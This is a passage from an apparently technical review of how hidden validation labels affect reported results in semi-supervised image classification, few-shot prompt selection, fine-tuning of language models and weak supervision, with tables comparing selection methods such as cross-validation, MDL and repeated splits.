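These results are compatible with the 2018 experiment. Oliver and colleagues called a validation set realistic if it was a tenth the size of the training set, while Huang and colleagues allowed it to be equally large. TMED-2 comes closest to the stricter definition, with a validation set 14% the size of its training set, and tuning on it still beat the CIFAR-10 settings for 9 of 13 methods. But that validation set has 235 labels, more than twice the 100 in the 2018 experiment. Choosing between settings was also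 easier, because the search for most methods covered learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03, a thousandfold range in which some values are bound to be much worse than others.

The small validation sets don't seem to have identified one best configuration. Huang and colleagues repeated the search five times and list the settings it chose on TissueMNIST. For Mean Teacher, the search could set the weight of the unlabelled term anywhere from 0.8 to 80, and the five chosen values ranged from 0.87 to 67.67. Perhaps the weight hardly matters when the other settings suit it, or 400 labels were too few to find the right one. Either way, the search was probably more useful for avoiding bad configurations than for finding the best one.

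They also measured how much unlabelled images help after realistic tuning, which the 2018 study didn't. The table shows the gain in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, over the best of three methods that used only labelled images.

| Semi-supervised method | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST | TMED-2 | AIROGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 12.4 | 3.7 | −0.2 | 5.7 |
| FlexMatch | 11.1 | 4.5 | −1.1 | −4.2 |
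| FixMatch | 9.3 | 2.9 | 0.2 | −4.5 |
| CoMatch | 14.1 | 0.2 | −3.0 | not run |
| Mean Teacher | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.2 | not run |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.6 | −1.4 | −4.4 | −3.2 |

Some large gains remain, but Mean Teacher did worse than the labelled-only methods on every dataset where it was tested, although it had clearly beaten the baseline in the 2018 comparison. The smaller validation sets alone can't be assumed to explain this, because the images, networks and baselines also differed. The labelled-only figure is also the best of three, apparently chosen by test accuracy, so the comparison slightly favours it.

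Huang and colleagues used only one split of each dataset into training and validation images, because repeating the experiments with other splits would have taken too much computation. This matters most for AIROGS, where only 60 of the 600 validation images show glaucoma. If a model correctly classifies about 70% of the images in each category, its balanced accuracy on this set has a standard deviation of about three points. Another draw of 600 images could well have led to different choices.

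### Making do with 200 validation images

*DMT* uses a finer score than accuracy on its 200 CIFAR-10 validation images, the sum of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct categories. If two models both classify an image correctly, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.6, their accuracy on that image is the same, but the first gets a higher score.

They found the score helpful for comparing similar set-ups, such as a few values of one hyperparameter. It failed when they compared models trained with and without mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup changes how confident a network is, so the score partly measures confidence rather than accuracy, and adding validation images wouldn't fix that.

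They also reduced the number of choices that required validation. They used the same value for the two hyperparameters that control how strongly their method discounts doubtful pseudo-labels. They picked the type and strength of image alterations at random during training, so they didn't have to tune either. These measures seem more promising than a cleverer score, because a method with fewer settings has less need for validation labels.

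However, the learning rate and several other training settings match those of an earlier method called Curriculum Labeling, so the 200 images probably weren't the only labelled data used to choose the settings. With 4,000 training labels, *DMT* reports an accuracy of 94.21%, against 94.02% for its own re-run of Curriculum Labeling. A 200-image validation set couldn't detect a difference of 0.19 points. The researchers measured it on 10,000 test images. It makes sense to use the small set for choosing settings, as a user has to, and the large one for ranking methods in a benchmark.

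### Papers that followed the advice only in part

The 2018 paper ended by warning against heavy tuning on unrealistically large validation sets, but later papers that cited it did not always follow this advice. In *Matching Distributions via Optimal Transport for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Taherkhani, Kazemi and colleagues (2020) say that they follow the 2018 paper's recommendations and include an analysis of small validation sets. Their method's measured error varied less on larger sets. But they used the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN validation sets to try five values for each of two hyperparameters and to choose the checkpoint.

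They did this for consistency with the methods in their results table, whose error rates Oliver and colleagues had published. This is reasonable if the aim is to rank methods under the old conditions, but their headline error of 3.11% on SVHN is still reported with a label count of only 1,000.

*Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Time Series Classification* made a more serious attempt at compromise in a neighbouring field. The paper acknowledged that a large validation set contradicts the promise of needing few labels, and used 1,000 validation labels where recent papers had used 4,000 or more. It chose this number partly because the 2018 small-validation experiment had shown some separation between methods at that size. The search that produced its reused settings took 1,500 labels in all. The semi-supervised methods showed their clearest advantage at 50 and 100 training labels, where the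 training count is most misleading because it omits the labels used in the search.

### Fixed settings and the labels behind them

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by not tuning at all. Huang and colleagues describe one on fungus species that used 4,141 training labels and no validation set, because its creators worried that selection on a small set would be unreliable. The same benchmark used 8,000 validation labels for Semi-Aves, a collection of bird photographs with 5,959 training labels, while USB used none for the same images.

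A paper that uses no validation set still has to get its hyperparameters from somewhere. To test copied settings, Huang and colleagues took values from each method's original CIFAR-10 code and checked that they reproduced the published CIFAR-10 results. Reusing such values in another CIFAR-10 experiment brings in labels outside the stated budget, but reusing them in an experiment on heart scans does not.

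Copying the CIFAR-10 settings works much better for some methods than for others. The next table gives balanced accuracy on three medical datasets, first after tuning and then with the copied settings.

| Method | PathMNIST | TMED-2 | AIROGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 79.1 / 79.7 | 95.1 / 95.7 | 66.9 / 65.5 |
| FlexMatch | 80.9 / 80.2 | 93.8 / 93.7 | 67.2 / 74.5 |
| MixMatch | 82.2 / 73.5 | 94.7 / 74.7 | 77.1 / training diverged |
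| Mean Teacher | 68.2 / 56.1 | 93.7 / 58.3 | not run |

FixMatch combines pseudo-labelling with consistency regularisation. It takes a pseudo-label from a lightly altered image and trains the network to predict that label on a heavily altered version. On all three datasets, its CIFAR-10 settings did about as well as tuned ones, so a fixed-settings result for FixMatch may be a decent guide for new users. With copied settings, MixMatch, which blends labelled and unlabelled images, lost 20 points on TMED-2 and failed to train on AIROGS. Tuning can also hurt, as it did for FlexMatch, which scored seven points lower when tuned on 600 AIROGS labels than with copied settings.

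A method's rank can therefore depend on how researchers choose its settings. Huang and colleagues recommend MixMatch as the most reliable method, whereas USB ranks FixMatch and FlexMatch clearly above it. Huang and colleagues suspect that MixMatch benefited from its speed, because in the same number of hours on AIROGS they tested 111 configurations of MixMatch and only 59 of FixMatch. Yet under the simple normal model of selection, the extra trials would improve the expected best candidate by only about 0.2 standard deviations, which seems far too little to explain a ten-point lead.

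Even studies that tune carefully can inherit settings without mentioning it. Oliver and colleagues chose a confidence threshold of 0.95 for pseudo-labelling after searching on the full validation sets. Huang and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.95 for four methods. Their search range for Mean Teacher's unlabelled weight was centred on 8 on a logarithmic scale, which is the value in the 2018 paper. Their code also descends from a reimplementation of the 2018 benchmark. They say they designed the ranges to cover common settings from earlier work, as a sensible user would. Still, part of the success of tuning with 400 labels may be due to earlier researchers' tuning with thousands of labels.

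Fixed settings can also be unfair to a method when conditions change. Oliver and colleagues reused their settings when they varied the number of training labels. On SVHN, virtual adversarial training held up well as labels became scarcer, while the Π-Model got steadily worse. They also reused their settings when they gave the network unlabelled images from the wrong categories, which sometimes made it less accurate than using no unlabelled images. They note that retuning might have narrowed the gap in that experiment.

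### Which checkpoint to report

Even with the hyperparameters fixed in advance, a researcher must still choose which checkpoint to report. Without a validation set, the researcher might use the last one, or stop when the training loss levels off, as Huang and colleagues did for their copied settings. They found that neighbouring checkpoints with similarly low training losses could differ by more than five points in test accuracy. This difference is larger than many of the gains in this literature, so a last-checkpoint result from a single run may depend heavily on luck.

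Reporting the best checkpoint instead of the last one avoids reporting a bad final checkpoint, but identifying the best one requires labels. Oliver and colleagues, Taherkhani and colleagues and the time-series paper all picked the checkpoint using validation labels. They used the same validation set to tune hyperparameters, so picking the checkpoint required no additional labels.

*DMT* reports the accuracy of a network whose parameters are a running average over training. This averaging needs no extra labels and should smooth out some of the variation between neighbouring checkpoints. The paper also averages its results over five runs. For a user with very few labels, averaging seems a better use of computing time than searching for the single best checkpoint.

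## Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning of language models

Most of the settings in the image experiments were numbers, such as a learning rate or a confidence threshold. Few-shot prompting of a language model also requires choosing how to word the task and arrange the examples. These choices can matter more than the numbers, and it is hard to tell a good prompt from a bad one by reading them.

### Why prompts need choosing

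Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put the same four labelled snippets of film reviews into a prompt in all 24 possible orders. With a good order, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 classified more than 90% of new snippets correctly, an accuracy comparable to that of models trained on over 60,000 labelled snippets. With other orders, its accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing.

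An order of prompt examples that works well for one model can work badly for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 51.6% with a model about half that size. Between the versions of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the orders' accuracies had a rank correlation of only 0.05, so an order's accuracy on the small model is almost no guide to its accuracy on the large one. Adding more examples to the prompt raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation between orders.

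The wording of the prompt also matters, including when a user fine-tunes the model on her examples. In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on 64 labelled examples of RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy ranged from 61.1% to 80.3% across five prompts, with all other settings the same.

A researcher with thousands of validation labels can try every prompt and keep the best one. Perez and colleagues studied how well a user could choose a prompt with only a few training examples.

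### Two selection rules that need no extra labels

The ideal choice is the learning algorithm $A$ with the lowest expected loss on new data:

$$\text{EL}(A,R)=\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}},D_{\text{val}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(A(D_{\text{train}},R);D_{\text{val}})\big]$$

In true few-shot learning, a researcher has neither a large validation set nor examples from other tasks, so she must use the few examples in $D_{\text{train}}$ both as training data and to estimate this quantity.

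Perez and colleagues tested two ways of getting an estimate from so little data. Both divide the training examples into $K$ folds. Cross-validation (CV) scores each fold after the model has seen all the other folds, and minimum description length (MDL) scores each fold after the model has seen only the earlier ones:

$$\text{CV}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(A(F_{\neg k},R);F_k\big),\qquad \text{MDL}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(A(F_{1:k-1},R);F_k\big)$$

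Here $F_k$ is the fold being scored, $F_{\neg k}$ is all the other folds, and $F_{1:k-1}$ is the folds before it. The second rule's name comes from data compression. A model that predicts each new label well from the earlier ones can encode the labels in fewer bits.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because five examples allow only six possible scores, so many prompts would tie.

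Suppose a user has five examples and two candidate prompts, A and B. The table shows made-up probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answers. In the MDL columns, the model gets no examples before answering the first question, one before answering the second, and so on. In the CV columns, it always gets the other four.

| Example | Prompt A, MDL | Prompt B, MDL | Prompt A, CV | Prompt B, CV |
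|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average loss | 2.08 | 1.75 | 1.23 | 1.43 |

MDL selects prompt B, mainly because B works better before the model has seen any examples, while cross-validation selects prompt A. Since the user will put all five examples in her final prompt, cross-validation comes closer to measuring what she needs. MDL takes less computation, though. These models process text from left to right, so a single pass through the prompt gives all five MDL scores, whereas cross-validation takes five passes.

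The order of the examples affects the result, so Perez and colleagues averaged both scores over all 120 possible orders of the five examples, making the selection about as thorough as five examples allow.

### Choosing prompts for factual questions

The main experiment used LAMA, a collection of facts that a model has to complete, such as the city where Dante was born. The facts cover 41 relations, including place of birth, and the model has to pick each answer from about 20,000 words. Perez and colleagues collected up to 16 prompts for each relation, with an average of 12. LAMA's creators had written some of these prompts, and the rest were automatic paraphrases or came from phrases in Wikipedia. The nine models tested ranged from a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

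Prompts chosen by cross-validation or minimum description length did slightly better than random ones, but were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate on average than the best prompts. The two methods closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. A smaller model with the best prompt often beat a larger one whose prompt was chosen by either method.

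Prompt selection also carries a substantial risk that the average obscures. For models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, cross-validation had about a 56% chance of choosing a better-than-average prompt, and MDL about 55%. Across all sizes, there was roughly a 27% chance that selection would reduce accuracy by about 13% compared with the average prompt. For GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the loss was 40% in one case out of 20.

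Perez and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Penalising prompts whose scores varied a lot between orders barely helped. With the largest model, the chance of beating the average prompt went from 50% to 51%.
- Increasing the number of examples from 5 to as many as 40 brought no consistent improvement. They ran this test only on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, because of the cost.
- Additional computation stopped helping early, after about one pass for MDL and one pass per example for cross-validation.
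- Other selection rules, including a Bayesian version of cross-validation and a mixture of the two main rules, chose prompts of similar quality.

The result at 40 examples is surprising because, under the simple normal model of selection, eight times as many labels should help noticeably, even if they don't identify the best prompt. But the extra examples also go into the prompt, which changes the task for every candidate, and the researchers had to sample 120 orders instead of averaging over all of them. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having more labels for selection.

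They found a similar pattern on RTE and two other classification tasks. In CommitmentBank (CB), the model judges whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. In Word-in-Context (WiC), it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even with only three or four prompts to choose from, cross-validation and MDL almost always chose less accurate ones than selection by validation accuracy did. On CB, the prompt chosen for the largest model had a 20% chance of losing 15% in accuracy compared with the average prompt. Depending on the model, the chance of improving on the average was between 38% and 82% on WiC, and between 1% and 83% on CB.

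Prompt tuning also helps models that need no examples. According to Perez and colleagues, CLIP's developers tuned its image descriptions on ImageNet's training labels and reported a 5% gain in accuracy from this step alone.

### ADAPET without its validation set

The second experiment concerned fine-tuning with ADAPET, which trains the language model ALBERT to judge whether each possible label is correct and to fill in hidden words from the rest of the text and the label. At the time, ADAPET was the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. ADAPET's developers had used validation examples to choose its settings.

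Perez and colleagues gave it 32 training examples per task and tested all 16 combinations of four checkpoints and four values for the share of words to hide. They always used the first prompt listed for each task, and repeated everything with four different training sets.

| How the settings were chosen | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best of 16 by validation score | 77.2 |
| Average of all 16 | 73.9 |
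| MDL | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Worst of 16 by validation score | 69.4 |

Neither rule beat a random choice, but selecting by validation score almost exactly reproduced ADAPET's published average of 77.3. This is fairly direct evidence that the published result depended on labels beyond the 32 training examples.

Without those labels, ADAPET fell below two earlier methods, PET at 74.1 and its iterative version, iPET, at 76.8. Perez and colleagues conclude that validation examples can give a false appearance of progress. The drop below iPET is large enough to take seriously, but the drop below PET is roughly the size of the standard error. ADAPET's cross-validation score had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across training sets, so its average over four sets has a standard error of about one point. The figures for PET and iPET are published results, and Perez and colleagues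 suspect that the developers of these methods used uncounted validation labels too.

A preliminary test with larger training sets suggested that cross-validation needed more than 2,000 or 3,000 examples to choose better-than-average settings on two of the tasks. On a third, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, even 9,000 weren't enough. A shortage of labels probably isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers retrained the model after choosing the settings, and two fine-tuning runs with identical settings can differ considerably. If the settings matter less than this variation, choosing among them won't be very useful, however many labels there are. Perez and colleagues suggest that keeping the best trained model, without retraining it, might work better.

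### How much of the best score is optimism

Both experiments appear to choose the "best" candidate and report its score on the same examples. For LAMA, the paper describes one group of 120 test questions per relation for each set of training examples and calls the winning prompts "test-chosen". It doesn't describe a separate group for scoring them. For ADAPET, the scores come from SuperGLUE's validation sets, which were also used to choose the best settings. The best scores are therefore somewhat inflated, beyond the real gain from oracle selection.

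The normal model of selection gives a rough estimate of how much of the best prompt's lead was luck. If the LAMA rules closed 20% to 40% of the gap and still fell 5 to 7 points short, the best prompt must have led the average one by about 6 to 12 points. The highest of 12 scores should be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so a lead of 9 points, near the middle of that range, would mean the prompts' measured accuracies had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If two prompts typically differ in correctness on 10% to 20% of the questions, luck on 120 questions would account for 1.2 to 2.5 points of the lead. Averaging over 41 relations doesn't remove this bias, because the best prompt is chosen separately for each relation.

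On these assumptions, a typical shortfall of 6 points would shrink to about 3.5 to 5 points. That still supports the claim that prior work benefited from validation labels, though the benefit was probably somewhat smaller than reported.

Perez and colleagues also tried one model's best prompt on other models, and it worked reasonably well on those of similar size. This is further evidence that the prompt's success was not pure luck, since luck in one model's answers shouldn't carry over to another's. The evidence is only partial, because similar models may find the same questions easy, and a prompt that is lucky for one may then be lucky for the other.

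Optimism probably makes up a larger share of ADAPET's lead, because some of SuperGLUE's validation sets are tiny. CB has 56 examples, COPA (a task about causes and effects) has 100, and WSC (a task about what a pronoun refers to) has 104. If each pair of 16 equally good settings disagreed on 10% of COPA's examples, the highest-scoring setting would beat the average by about 4 points through luck alone, and the actual lead was 3.7. On RTE, which has 277 examples, luck would account for only about 1 point of the 5.9-point lead. By the same calculation across all eight tasks, with 5% to 10% disagreement, optimism would account for about 1 to 2 points of the overall 3.3-point lead.

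This estimate is crude, particularly because checkpoints from the same run are not independent candidates. But the most important finding doesn't depend on the best score, because it compares cross-validation and MDL with the average of the 16 settings, and neither method beat that average.

### Combining prompts with PET

Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that users who can combine several prompts don't need to find the best one. They had developed pattern-exploiting training (PET), which works in three steps.

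In pattern-exploiting training (PET), the user writes several patterns that turn each text into a fill-in-the-blank question, and chooses a word for each label. For instance, a pattern for finding reports of drug side effects might add the question "Is this sentence related to an adverse drug effect?", and the model would fill in "yes" or "no". PET then fine-tunes a separate model for each combination of pattern and label words. It uses these models together to label a larger collection of unlabelled texts, and trains a new classifier on those labels. A bad pattern may produce a bad model, but combining the models' predictions can reduce its effect on the labels.

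To test this, Schick and Schütze wrote 23 patterns for each of three tasks: sorting news articles, sorting questions by topic and predicting the star ratings of reviews. They used 10 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. PET consistently beat even the best individual pattern. This comparison is strict because choosing the best of 23 patterns by reported accuracy gives that pattern an unfair advantage.

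PET needed only about four good patterns to get close to its accuracy with all 23. When the researchers added nonsense patterns made of random words to three good ones, accuracy barely changed, even when the nonsense patterns made up more than half of the total.

PET must have benefited from unlabelled texts as well as from combining patterns. Even with just one pattern, its final classifier, which used those texts, beat the average model trained on a single pattern without them. A user without unlabelled texts could generate some. With texts written by GPT-2, accuracy stayed within one point of the original in nearly all cases.

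### A test on tasks without validation labels

Schick and Schütze then applied PET to RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks, such as spotting complaints on Twitter or sorting questions from bank customers into 77 categories. Each task has 50 labelled examples and no validation set, and the benchmark's organisers keep the test labels private, so researchers have no large labelled set to tune on.

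PET averaged 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for people without specialist knowledge. It came close to the human score on 7 of the 11 tasks, but on one of those seven, the people did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) later reported a score of 75.8 for T-Few, a fine-tuning method, using the prompts that came with the dataset.

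These results show that good few-shot performance is possible without validation labels from the target task. But they don't quite show that PET worked with only 50 labels, because Schick and Schütze used their three earlier tasks to decide how to phrase the patterns, how many to write and which hyperparameters to keep. For example, they had tried five learning rates and found two that worked well everywhere. This is multi-distribution few-shot learning under the classification that Perez and colleagues proposed.

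This is still a fair way to develop a method, because the labels came from other tasks and a new user can adopt the same patterns and settings without collecting more labels. It is harder to say whether those choices will suit the new user's task. Schick and Schütze acknowledge that a user can't know in advance how well PET will perform, and that RAFT's hidden labels prevented them from checking which of their decisions had helped.

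They did find a useful way to spot failed training runs without extra labels. A run has probably failed if the model gets under half of its own training examples right or gives every text the same label. On RAFT, these checks led them to train longer on two tasks. On a third, the model gave every unlabelled text the same label, but 49 of the 50 training examples also shared one label, so they made no change.

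### Ranking orders without labels

Lu and colleagues looked for a score for picking a good order without labels. They noticed that bad orders usually made the model give one answer far too often, so they preferred orders that produced a balanced mix of answers.

Their method first has the language model write new examples in the style of the training ones. It discards the labels the model wrote, since these may be wrong, and then classifies the texts again with each candidate order. If $p_v$ is the share of texts that receive label $v$, the score is

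$$\text{GlobalE}=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v.$$

Semi-supervised methods minimise the same entropy formula to encourage confident predictions on individual images. Here it measures how balanced the predictions are over the whole collection of texts, so higher is better. A second score, LocalE, averages the entropy of the individual predictions and favours orders that make the model less confident.

Across 11 classification tasks and models of different sizes, GlobalE improved accuracy by an average of 13% relative to an average order, and LocalE by 9.6%. The next table shows accuracy on film reviews for four sizes of GPT-2. Each selection method keeps the four highest-ranked of 24 orders, and the figures are averages over those four. The alternative in the third column holds out two of the four training examples for validation.

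| Parameters | Average order | Split training examples | GlobalE | Best by validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 58.9% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.3 billion | 61.0% | 64.2% | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 74.5% | 75.1% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.8% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 86.1% |

For the three larger models, GlobalE closed 72% to 78% of the gap between the average order and the best ones. The true share may be slightly higher, because the orders in the last column were selected and scored on the same 256 validation examples. This is much better than the 20% to 40% in the LAMA experiment, although the tasks differ and reordering examples is a narrower problem than choosing the wording.

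The possible gain was smaller with the largest version of GPT-3. GlobalE raised average accuracy over the 11 tasks from 80.6% to 81.7%, while selection by validation labels reached 84.2%.

The score also relies on the labels being about equally common. If one label is much more common than the others, an order that produces balanced answers must produce some wrong ones. GlobalE reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 49.2% to 46.1% on a question-sorting task with unequal categories, but it helped on other unbalanced tasks. It is probably a poor choice when label frequencies are expected to be very unequal.

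Selecting an order this way requires no extra labels, but Lu and colleagues needed labels during development to learn that bad orders tend to produce unbalanced answers. They also chose to keep four orders after preliminary experiments. As with PET, new users can benefit from this knowledge without repeating the work. The results on film reviews are somewhat weaker evidence, because Lu and colleagues used the same dataset to study what goes wrong with bad orders.

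### Repeated splits

Zheng and colleagues agreed that few-shot methods need honest model selection, but proposed a different way to do it. Their method splits the labelled examples randomly into equal training and validation halves, repeats this several times, and chooses the settings with the best average validation score. Adding more repetitions still leaves half the examples for validation each time, whereas adding more folds in ordinary cross-validation makes each validation fold smaller.

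They compared the methods by fine-tuning DeBERTa with PET on seven SuperGLUE tasks. The table gives the average test score and the rank correlation between validation and test scores over all the settings they tried.

| Method | Test score, 64 labels | Correlation, 64 labels | Test score, 32 labels | Correlation, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 78.7 | 0.44 | 74.6 | 0.31 |
| MDL | 77.0 | 0.37 | 69.8 | 0.24 |
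| Repeated splits | 79.0 | 0.72 | 73.6 | 0.57 |

Repeated splits ranked the settings much more reliably but didn't always lead to a higher test score. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions also hold with 32 labels, but cross-validation scored a point higher there, probably because its models trained on 24 examples and the repeated-split models on only 16. A user could avoid this disadvantage by using repeated splits to choose the settings and then retraining on all 32 examples, as Zheng and colleagues recommend for practical use.

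Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold contains a single example, did particularly badly. With 64 labels, its correlation with test scores was −0.80 on BoolQ and −0.51 on RTE, so it tended to favour the worse settings. The LAMA experiment also used leave-one-out cross-validation, so a different rule might have chosen better prompts. However, the two experiments aren't closely comparable, because for LAMA Perez and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models and averaged over every order of the examples.

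The correlation of 0.57 with 32 labels seems to contradict the ADAPET result, in which 32 labels were useless for selection. The results may differ because the two studies searched over different kinds of candidates. Zheng and colleagues included different prompts in their search, and on RTE, test scores varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with only 0.5 points when they changed how often they evaluated checkpoints. Perez and colleagues fixed ADAPET's prompt and searched only over checkpoints and the share of hidden words. The selection-gain formula implies that searching among candidates of similar quality can't gain much, whichever rule the user follows.

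When Zheng and colleagues re-evaluated the competing methods with repeated splits, ADAPET did better than it had in the earlier test. On ALBERT, it averaged 74.4, ahead of PET at 70.7 and both versions of iPET at about 72. On DeBERTa, ADAPET and PET tied at 79.0. ADAPET's earlier fall below PET therefore does not seem to be stable. Earlier papers had also overestimated some scores and underestimated others. PET's COPA score fell from a published 95.0 to 81.8, and its RTE score rose from 69.8 to 72.8.

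According to the paper, the re-evaluation used 32 labelled examples for training. PET's scores on DeBERTa are identical to those from the 64-label experiment, so another 32 examples apparently served for validation. If so, these results used 64 labels in total, which matters when comparing them with earlier results at "32 examples". The discrepancy is much smaller than in the image benchmarks, but it shows how easily validation labels can be left out of a description, even in a paper about fair evaluation.

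### A benchmark that withholds validation data

Another response was to exclude the extra data through the benchmark's rules. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) created a benchmark of 20 language datasets with no validation examples or unlabelled texts for the test tasks. They argue that few-shot learning is meant for cases where collecting more data is expensive, and that filtering unlabelled texts can be expensive too. Under these rules, PET would have to generate its own texts.

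Researchers can still choose settings on other datasets, but they must then use the same settings for all the test tasks. This makes FLEX a standard test of both multi-distribution few-shot learning and models without additional training.

FLEX's test problems are also less uniform than usual. Each has one to five examples per category, with more for some categories than others. Researchers test every method on the same 90 problems per dataset and publish each result separately, which allows paired comparisons.

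FLEX and RAFT prevent the use of a large validation set from the target task more reliably than a paper's promise not to use one. Neither can be used to tell whether a method's designers had previously worked on the same public datasets. This is a greater concern for FLEX because it reuses well-known datasets.

### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

Many of the most dramatic figures come from the era of older models such as GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, or shortly afterwards. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies from 2024 that found gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. With Llama-2-70B-chat, the difference between the best and worst prompts reached 45 points, and the worst scored only 9.4%. In the same family, the 70-billion-parameter model was slightly more sensitive than the 7-billion-parameter one, although more accurate on average.

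More recent work suggests that some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Many scoring programs accept only exact wording, so a correct answer in a different format counts as wrong. When another language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between prompts and the models' ranking became more consistent. If this holds widely, part of the gain from tuning a prompt on validation labels comes from finding a format that the scoring program accepts.

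In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science exam questions reduced the accuracy of two smaller models, each with about 7 billion parameters, by 6 to 10 points. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording changed overall accuracy only modestly across 13 models and four benchmarks. However, for some combinations of model and benchmark, more than 23% of individual answers switched between right and wrong.

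For hidden validation sets, the change in overall accuracy matters more than changes in individual answers. If two prompts get different questions right but have the same overall accuracy, a validation set can't help choose between them, though one may score higher on it by chance. Oracle selection among reasonable prompts therefore probably helps less with current models than it did in 2021, at least on questions with clear answers.

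Prompt wording may matter more for open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine creatures from another planet and scores how much these differ from life on Earth. Between pairs of the six wordings tested, the rank correlation of models' scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.2 with one wording and 8.0 with another. These scores measure novelty rather than accuracy, but someone who picked the wording after seeing them could change which model scored higher.

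Users can also leave the search to an automatic prompt optimiser, which generates many prompts and keeps the ones that score best. This saves human effort, but scoring the prompts usually requires labelled examples. Hu and Tang's self-rewriting loops used up to 256 labelled questions for selection. Even if the finished prompt contains no examples, its label budget has to include those questions and any labelled examples the program used to write the candidate prompts.

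## Training on labels from rules and other weak sources

Weak supervision begins with thousands of labels, many of them wrong, whereas few-shot methods begin with a handful of correct ones. The user typically writes rules, also known as labelling functions. Each rule labels any text that matches a pattern and leaves the rest unlabelled. If several rules match the same text, a majority vote can decide the label.

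*Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reviewer who found a film "enjoyable but for the wrong reasons", thought its action scenes laughable and still considered it worth seeing. One rule labels any review containing "laughable" as negative, which is wrong here, but two other rules label the review positive and outvote it. If "laughable" were the only pattern to match, the wrong label would stand, and the rule would make the same mistake on other fond reviews of bad films.

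WRENCH, a widely used benchmark for weak supervision, includes five rules for labeling film reviews from IMDb. Together the rules cover 88% of the reviews, and their majority vote is correct about 74% of the time.

### Why training has to stop early

A language model trained on these labels can become more accurate than the labels themselves. Because of its pretraining, it tends to learn the general difference between positive and negative reviews before it learns the quirks of the rules. With further training it learns the quirks too, and its accuracy falls back towards that of the rules, so the best checkpoint comes partway through training.

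Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested how much this depends on pretraining. They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on weak labels and tracked how well each version agreed with the weak and ground-truth labels. The standard version, pretrained on about 100 billion words, matched the ground truth better than the weak labels early in training. Models pretrained on far less text fitted the weak labels faster and struggled to beat them at any point.

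Ground-truth labels make it easy to tell when to stop training. *Meta Self-Refinement* describes using a ground-truth validation set for early stopping and hyperparameter tuning as standard practice in weak supervision. WRENCH provides 2,500 such labels for IMDb and 12,000 for AGNews, a collection of news articles.

### Selection with and without ground truth

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the methods depend on these labels, using eight English datasets from WRENCH. Four involve classifying texts, two involve identifying relations between things mentioned in a text, and two involve finding names of people, places and so on. They compared five methods, all built on the same RoBERTa model:

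- Plain fine-tuning trains on the weak labels as if they were correct.
- L2R gives each weakly labelled example a weight, chosen so that training on the weighted examples improves performance on the validation set.
- MLC also learns from the validation set, but corrects the weak labels instead of weighting them.
- BOND trains a model on the weak labels, then uses that model's predictions as new training labels.
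- COSINE does much the same with confident predictions, and adds a loss term that helps the model to keep different categories apart.

In L2R and MLC, the validation labels influence every training update as well as the choice of model, so calling them "validation labels" understates their role.

The researchers selected hyperparameters and checkpoints in three ways: by ground-truth validation labels, by labels that the rules gave to the same validation texts, and with no validation data, using five random sets of hyperparameters. They measured each method's relative gain over the weak labels,

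$$G=\frac{P_{\text{method}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $P$ is accuracy or a similar score on the test set. This is a sensible baseline because a user can apply the rules directly to new texts, without training anything.

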